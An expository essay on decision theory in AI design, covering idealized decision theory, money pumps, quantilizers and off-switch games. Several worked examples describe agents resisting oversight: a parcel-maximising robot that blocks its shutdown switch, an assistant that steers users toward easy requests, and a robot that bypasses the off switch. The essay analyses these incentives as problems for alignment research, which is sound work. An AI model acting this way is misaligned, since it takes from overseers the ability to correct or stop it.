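These models were small by current standards, and the training required questions with known answers. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* adds that the method makes better use of a model's existing reasoning abilities but gives it no new component for monitoring its own thinking. De Sabbata and colleagues also describe work by Arora and Zanette, who took models already trained to write long chains of reasoning and shortened those chains on mathematical problems by adding a length penalty to the reward for correct answers. For an agent that searches the web or runs programs, the penalty would have to include those actions as well as the tokens.

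The right penalty for each reasoning token also depends on what the reasoning is for. All of these methods score reasoning by whether the final answer is correct, but a preference between two outcomes has no correct answer to check. In Ajayi and colleagues' tests, turning reasoning off reduced the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score for order from 58.2 to 25.3 per cent. A developer who set the penalty using only mathematics questions would not see this kind of loss.

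## How closely AI design should follow ideal theory

A developer can train a system by reward without asking what an ideal agent would choose. A designer who wants to use decision theory can write it into the program as code to run, treat it as a specification for the program to approximate, or use it to analyse what a program is likely to do. An objection to one of these uses may not apply to the others.

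### Three uses in one delivery robot

Suppose a firm is building a robot that carries parcels across a town. The robot can cross a canal by a bridge, which takes 4 minutes if the bridge is open and 24 if it is closed and the robot has to turn back. The long way round always takes 10 minutes. If the chance of closure is 20 per cent, the bridge takes 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 24 = 8 minutes on average, so the robot should try it. The long way is better once the chance of closure is above 30 per cent. With only two options and two states, the firm can program the robot to apply the expected utility formula directly.

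Planning a whole round is harder, because fifteen parcels can go out in about 1.3 trillion different orders, and traffic and closures are uncertain. The firm might therefore have the robot always go to the nearest remaining address. To find out how good this rule is, the engineer can calculate the best order for a few test rounds on a large computer. If the rule averages 66 minutes and the best order 60, no other rule could save more than six minutes. The theory then serves as a specification, and the robot never has to run it. (Bounded optimality would give a different specification, because it also counts the time the robot spends calculating.)

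As an example of analysis, suppose the firm trained the robot by giving it a point for every parcel delivered. The robot can deliver three parcels by noon and eight by evening, and there is an even chance that a supervisor will switch it off at noon. If it leaves the switch alone, it will average 5.5 points. If it blocks the switch, which takes as long as delivering one parcel, it will get 7. An agent that maximised points would therefore block the switch. This gives the firm a reason to test for the behaviour, but a trained robot might not block the switch, just as language models did not work harder for the prizes their fitted utilities ranked highly.

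### The case for studying the ideal first

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that designers need an exact account of good decisions before they can have much confidence in an approximation. They want a formal process that identifies an agent's best action from a description of the environment and the agent within it. This process would be impossible to run, but being able to write it down would show that one understood the problem.

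Soares and Fallenstein don't think testing can replace this understanding. In a 2002 experiment, Bird and Layzell used an algorithm that imitates natural selection to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests in a simulation without radio waves would not have revealed this possibility. Soares and Fallenstein expect a system more intelligent than its programmers to meet situations the programmers never imagined, let alone tested.

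The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares AI design to programming a computer to play chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play perfectly if it had enough time. Deep Blue beat the world champion 46 years later. It could not search every line of play, but it used game trees and backtracking search, which are also the basis of the perfect method.

For some goals, we don't know even an impractical solution. MIRI's example is a program that makes as much diamond as possible, running on a computer the size of Jupiter. The known brute-force method, a bounded version of AIXI, treats programs as hypotheses about its observations. This works if the goal is to maximize a score that a box outputs, because each hypothesis predicts a score for each plan. But the method has no way to count the carbon atoms in the world that a hypothesis describes. And if the system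 can open the box, the highest-scoring plan may be to open it and change the score. More computing power would not solve either problem.

Soares and Fallenstein find a similar gap in decision theory. To compare actions, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each of them, although it will take only one. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given each action. If the agent is a deterministic program and the theorist has a full description of it, most actions have probability zero, so the probabilities of outcomes given those actions are undefined. Adding a little randomness to avoid this can produce strange answers. Suppose a robot will take the best action only if a cosmic ray strikes its processor. If it takes that action, it is probably damaged, so evidential reasoning might rate the action poorly.

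They also describe a blackmail case in which evidential decision theory does badly. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. He sends a letter demanding $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The letter explains all this. Once the AI has received the letter, paying would prove that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. An AI that follows this advice loses $100 million whenever there is no scandal and $150 million whenever there is one, an average of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An AI that refuses loses only $0.6 million on average, since paying never prevents a scandal.

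Causal decision theory recommends refusing, but it needs a model in which the agent's action is a single item that can be changed while its causes stay the same. In a real machine, many transistors produce the action. If thinking harder makes a robot overheat, a model that leaves out the transistors may miss an important effect of the choice. Soares and Fallenstein think a better model could plausibly handle this, but they don't know how to build one in general.

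### Why not let the system correct itself?

Soares and Fallenstein use a case called Retro Blackmail to argue against leaving decision theory to an intelligent system, which programmers might hope to do because the system would have reasons to improve its own methods. In this case, a researcher has an AI's original source code and can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, the AI has a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays, and he takes this chance into account.

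A causal theorist treats the researcher's forecast as independent of the rewrite, because the researcher bases it on the old code. If the researcher has predicted that the AI will pay, the rewrite only increases the loss from $100 million to $150 million. An AI that reasoned this way and was certain of the prediction would spend up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite. An AI that followed functional decision theory would rewrite itself and escape the threat.

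This is good evidence that a causal agent would not repair itself the way Soares and Fallenstein want. It is weaker evidence about what people should build, because a causal theorist writing the original code would create an agent that refuses. She might also deny that the later AI has made a mistake. As Soares and Fallenstein warn, heuristics that approximate causal reasoning will approximate its faults, but people disagree about which of its recommendations are faults.

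Their own favoured theory was unfinished. One version lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and searches for a proof that some policy would lead to the best one, then the next best, and so on. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. By their standards, this gives the right answer to Retro Blackmail, but it can fail on a trivial program because anything follows from a false assumption. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", which scores 1, while "Medium" would score 2 and "High" 3. One can prove that the program does not output "Medium", and therefore that if it outputs "Medium", it scores 3. The procedure may therefore name "Medium" as the program's best policy.

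Being good at prediction can also harm the agent. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, a human and an AI each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows that the AI can predict her, so she writes 9, and the AI does best by writing 1.

Soares and Fallenstein suggest that, if nobody solves these problems in time, designers might be able to build a system that works out which decision theory people would have wanted after more thought. They point out that the designers would first have to trust the system to make that decision.

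### What the argument supports

Bensinger explains in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI studied these puzzles because they indicate holes in our understanding of good reasoning, not because it was trying to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". MIRI compares its aim to probability theory, which helps researchers find out what a learning system can't learn, even though nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

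The argument therefore supports using ideal theory as a specification and for analysis, but how strongly depends on whether the practical method will resemble the ideal one. Chess is a favourable example, and sorting is a less favourable one. A computer with unlimited time could sort 20 names by trying all 2.4 billion billion orders. Merge sort, a standard method, needs fewer than 70 comparisons, and nothing in the brute-force solution suggests it. The brute-force solution does define what counts as sorted, which is useful for checking results. But people already knew what sorted means, whereas they still dispute what counts as a good decision.

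Some machine-learning researchers doubt that work on ideal decision theory will matter for the first powerful systems. Those systems may come from training methods that have little to do with the theory, and may arrive before it is ready. Supporters can reply that probability theory and game theory influenced the design of game-playing networks. That is evidence that theory can help, but both theories were already mature by then.

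### Do rival theories recommend different machines?

Causal, evidential and functional theorists may not need to settle their dispute before they build an AI. People sympathetic to causal decision theory have pointed out that they would not build an AI that always did what the theory recommends. If someone will predict the machine's behaviour, all three theories favour building one that takes one box in Newcomb's problem. If one designer is building twins, all three favour making them cooperate with each other. Yudkowsky and Soares present functional decision theory as a normative principle for action, so a philosophical dispute would remain, but engineers could ignore it.

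One defender of this claim later became less sure that it held for agents whose choices are correlated without any causal link. Two firms designing robots for the same narrow streets could face such a problem. Each firm can design its robot to give way or to push in when it meets the other firm's. If both robots give way, each firm gets 2, and if both push in, each gets 1. If only one pushes in, its firm gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The engineers at both firms studied the same textbooks, and each team thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will choose the same design as its own.

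| Design | Average result by evidential reasoning | Result by causal reasoning, if the other gives way with probability p |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 | 2p |
| Push in | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 | 2p + 1 |

An evidential theorist builds a robot that gives way, while a causal theorist builds one that pushes in. If one firm made both robots, the causal theorist would also make them give way, because her design would determine what both did. She could also agree with the evidential theorist if the robots could read each other's programs, since she could then build one that gives way only to robots that would give way in return.

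Functional decision theory's recommendation depends on whether the two teams are carrying out the same reasoning. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a model of someone's reasoning, so a tiny change in how the other team works could reverse the recommendation. The rival theories agree about many machines, but disagreements may become common if many firms use similar methods to build systems that deal with one another.

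### Will exploitation make an AI coherent?

Other researchers thought designers would have little choice, because any sufficiently advanced AI would end up maximising expected utility. If its preferences were incoherent, someone could exploit them, so it would have a reason to make them coherent. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They say that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that doing so is often impractical.

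The most extensive version of the argument, by Johan Gustafsson, begins with a money pump against incomplete preferences. Suppose the delivery robot prefers a pharmacy round that pays $100 to the same round for $90, but has no preference between a bakery round and either of these. Someone offers to swap its $100 pharmacy round for the bakery round, and later to swap the bakery round for the $90 pharmacy round. The robot may accept both offers, since neither gives it something it likes less than what it has. It then has a round that pays $10 less than the one it started with.

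Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that the robot can avoid the loss if it never accepts an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it has turned down the pharmacy round at $100, it must refuse the same round at $90. Petersen proposed a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. But two robots with the same preferences and the same offer may now have to choose differently because they gave up different options earlier. Gustafsson's argument assumes that what is rational now doesn't depend on such past options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these replies give strong reason to doubt that assumption.

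The dispute resembles the one about resolute choice, and I don't expect a money pump to settle it. Thornley made his reply as a claim about AI and took no position on what rationality requires. The reply is stronger as a claim about AI, because a rule that a program could follow is enough to show that an advanced system could avoid exploitation without complete preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Adam Bales (not the Bales who defended act utilitarianism), who argued in 2023 that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have substantial drawbacks and limited benefits. If the robot's inconsistencies lose it $30 a year and removing them would cost $200 in computing, its owner should leave them alone. Competition may also reduce the losses, since a rival trader can offer the robot better terms than the one exploiting it. However, cycles are rare in larger language models, which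 suggests that training can produce some coherence without anyone exploiting the models.

Limited computation may force an agent to choose between coherence and good results. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Camara showed in 2022 that an agent can make coherent choices in polynomial time for certain simple classes of utility function, but not for many others. In those other cases, the agent may have to either approximately maximize its utility function and break the axioms, or satisfy the axioms and give up on even approximately maximizing its original utility function.

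Even if we knew that an AI maximised expected utility, we could predict little about what it would do. A robot that never moves, for example, maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to staying still and 0 to everything else. The earlier prediction about the off switch depended on assuming that the robot maximised parcels. Researchers can instead make predictions by studying how a system was trained, what kinds of system will be profitable, or what a system can compute with its resources. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think researchers have neglected the last of these.

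These arguments count against programming an agent to calculate expected utility, and they limit the use of expected utility for analysis. Only the argument about completeness challenges the criterion itself. The claim that coherence takes too many resources depends on comparing those resources with the benefit, and a designer can use expected utility to make that comparison.

### Choosing from the best tenth

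Some designs deliberately avoid maximising. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random from the better plans that a trusted policy might produce. Its designer chooses this base policy, such as the way human couriers pick routes, and a fraction q. The program ranks the policy's possible plans by estimated utility, keeps the top plans that together make up a fraction q of the policy's probability, and picks one at random, weighted by its probability under the policy.

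The design limits harms that the estimate has overlooked. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. If c(a) is the cost of plan a, and is never negative, then

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base policy

With q = 0.1, the expected cost is therefore at most ten times what it would have been. The designer doesn't need to know which plans are costly.

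Suppose couriers take 1,000 routes equally often, and one crosses wet concrete, which causes $5,000 of damage. That route is also very short, so the robot estimates that it is the best.

| q | Chance of taking the damaging route | Expected damage per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the couriers) | 0.1% | $5 |
| 0.1 | 1% | $50 |
| 0.01 | 10% | $500 |
| 0.001 (take the top route) | 100% | $5,000 |

The bound is reassuring only if the base policy is safe enough, because ten times a small chance of catastrophe may still be too much. Applying the method separately to each step of a plan also weakens the bound. If the damage requires a sequence of five unusual steps, and each becomes ten times as likely, the whole sequence becomes 100,000 times as likely.

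A designer who maximises expected utility may choose to build a quantilizer, even though a quantilizer does not itself maximise. Suppose that, before counting any damage, the top route is worth $10 more than an average one, and a random route from the top tenth is worth $7 more. Suppose the designer also thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the damaging route, which would cost $5,000, is ranked first, and a 10 per cent chance that it is somewhere in the top tenth. Compared with an average route without damage, taking the top route is then worth 10 − 0.01 × 5,000 = −$40 on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a 1 per cent chance of picking the damaging route if it is in the top tenth, so it is worth 7 − 0.1 × 0.01 × 5,000 = $2. Copying the couriers is worth −$5, so the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of the three.

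If she could calculate those probabilities for each route, she could instead subtract the expected damage from the robot's estimates and have it maximise the result. The quantilizer is attractive when she can't do this, or doesn't trust the robot to do it. A designer who has no probabilities and cares only about the bound is using a different criterion, closer to guarding against the worst case.

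### Preferences with deliberate gaps

Thornley has also suggested using incomplete preferences to build agents that neither seek nor avoid being shut down. The robot that delivers three parcels by noon or eight by evening blocked its switch because it preferred the longer day. Suppose we give it preferences only between days of the same length. It would then prefer eight parcels by evening to seven, and three by noon to two, but have no preference between a day that ends at noon and one that ends in the evening.

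The robot also needs a rule for gambles. A simple one is to reject an option if another does at least as well for every length of day that both could produce, and better for at least one. Blocking the switch leads to seven parcels by evening. Leaving it alone leads to eight if the supervisor doesn't press it, so the robot has a reason not to spend time blocking it. If blocking took no time, the rule would neither favor nor forbid it, so the robot might still block the switch by chance.

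Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the idea to assistants that work in many contexts. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 10 for an easy request and 4 for a hard one. If it adds up its rewards over the day, it gains 6 by persuading the user to make an easy request instead of a hard one. Telling it to care about a different task in each context doesn't remove this incentive, because it still gets more total reward in some contexts than in others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant should have complete preferences among histories with the same schedule of contexts and no preferences between different schedules. It would then try to do each task well without a reliable tendency to change which tasks it was given.

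Another reason they give for such gaps in preferences is to represent people faithfully. For example, someone may have no settled preference between two careers. An assistant with complete preferences might steer her towards one before she has formed a view.

Nobody yet knows how to produce these preferences in large systems. Thornley and co-workers described a training method in 2024, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues caution that it may not work for switching between contexts. They add that many existing programs are safe for simpler reasons. For example, a route planner stops when it finds a route or runs out of time, and it can't represent its own off switch. If powerful systems stayed within such limits, designers might not need incomplete preferences.

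The robot violates the completeness axiom, but a firm with complete preferences could still build it. The firm could value a working off switch more than the parcels it might lose, and choose this design because it has the highest expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rationality requires complete preferences, but the design does not depend on that claim.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

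Another approach is to design a machine that maximizes expected utility but is uncertain about the utilities. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that acts for a human but doesn't know exactly what she wants. The robot moves first, and it can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or wait for her to decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the plan is to take a short cut through a hospital. The robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that this is worth 40 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −50. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows what she wants and decides correctly, she will allow the plan only when it is worth 40, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. Waiting, like a useful calculation, is valuable because its result may change what happens.

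If the human is sometimes wrong, whether the robot should wait for her decision depends on how confident it is in the plan. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the plan is worth. Waiting is worth 24 − 44e, and the robot should wait if e is below about 45 per cent. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the plan is worth 40 should wait only if e is below about 6 per cent. A robot that is certain of this would gain nothing by waiting.

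The original analysis relied on particular assumptions about the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality. The choice depends on only five statistics. Designers can use them to work out when such a robot will wait, but the robot can still choose wrongly if its beliefs are inaccurate. Suppose the robot in the hospital believes the human is wrong half the time, but she is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. It will go ahead and get 4 on average, although waiting would have been worth 21.8.

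A perfectly rational human may not be enough either, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their model, the AI can know things the human doesn't. For example, suppose only the AI knows whether a parcel is sturdy or fragile, and only the human knows whether the path is smooth or rough, with even chances of each. A sturdy parcel is worth 10 on either path. A fragile one is worth 40 on a smooth path and −50 on a rough one.

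If the robot always waits, the human will stop it on rough paths, because the average value there is −20. The overall average is then 12.5, since sturdy parcels arrive only half the time. If the robot waits with fragile parcels and goes ahead with sturdy ones, the overall average is 15. The robot therefore bypasses the off switch half the time under the best joint plan, even though it and the human have the same goal and neither makes a mistake.

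In this example, the robot could also get 15 by telling the human what it is carrying and always waiting. Garber and colleagues found that more communication never lowers the best average result, but limited communication can make an AI defer less. So a firm can't assume that its robot will defer more just because the robot shares some of what it knows.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier version of the off-switch game because the robot in it doesn't learn what the human prefers. The paper instead uses a signalling game, in which one player has to infer what the other knows from the other's actions. It also allows for bounded rationality and for options that can't be compared. Both matter for real users, whose choices may reflect a mistake or an unsettled preference instead of a stable utility.

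This design follows the ideal more closely than the others discussed here, because both the robot and its designer can maximise expected utility. But when the human never makes mistakes and knows everything relevant, the robot doesn't need expected utility to conclude that it should wait, because waiting is at least as good as going ahead or switching off, whatever the plan is worth. The robot needs the theory in harder cases, where it has to weigh its own judgement against the human's. A designer who doesn't trust the robot's estimate of the human's mistakes might get higher expected utility by building a robot that always waits.
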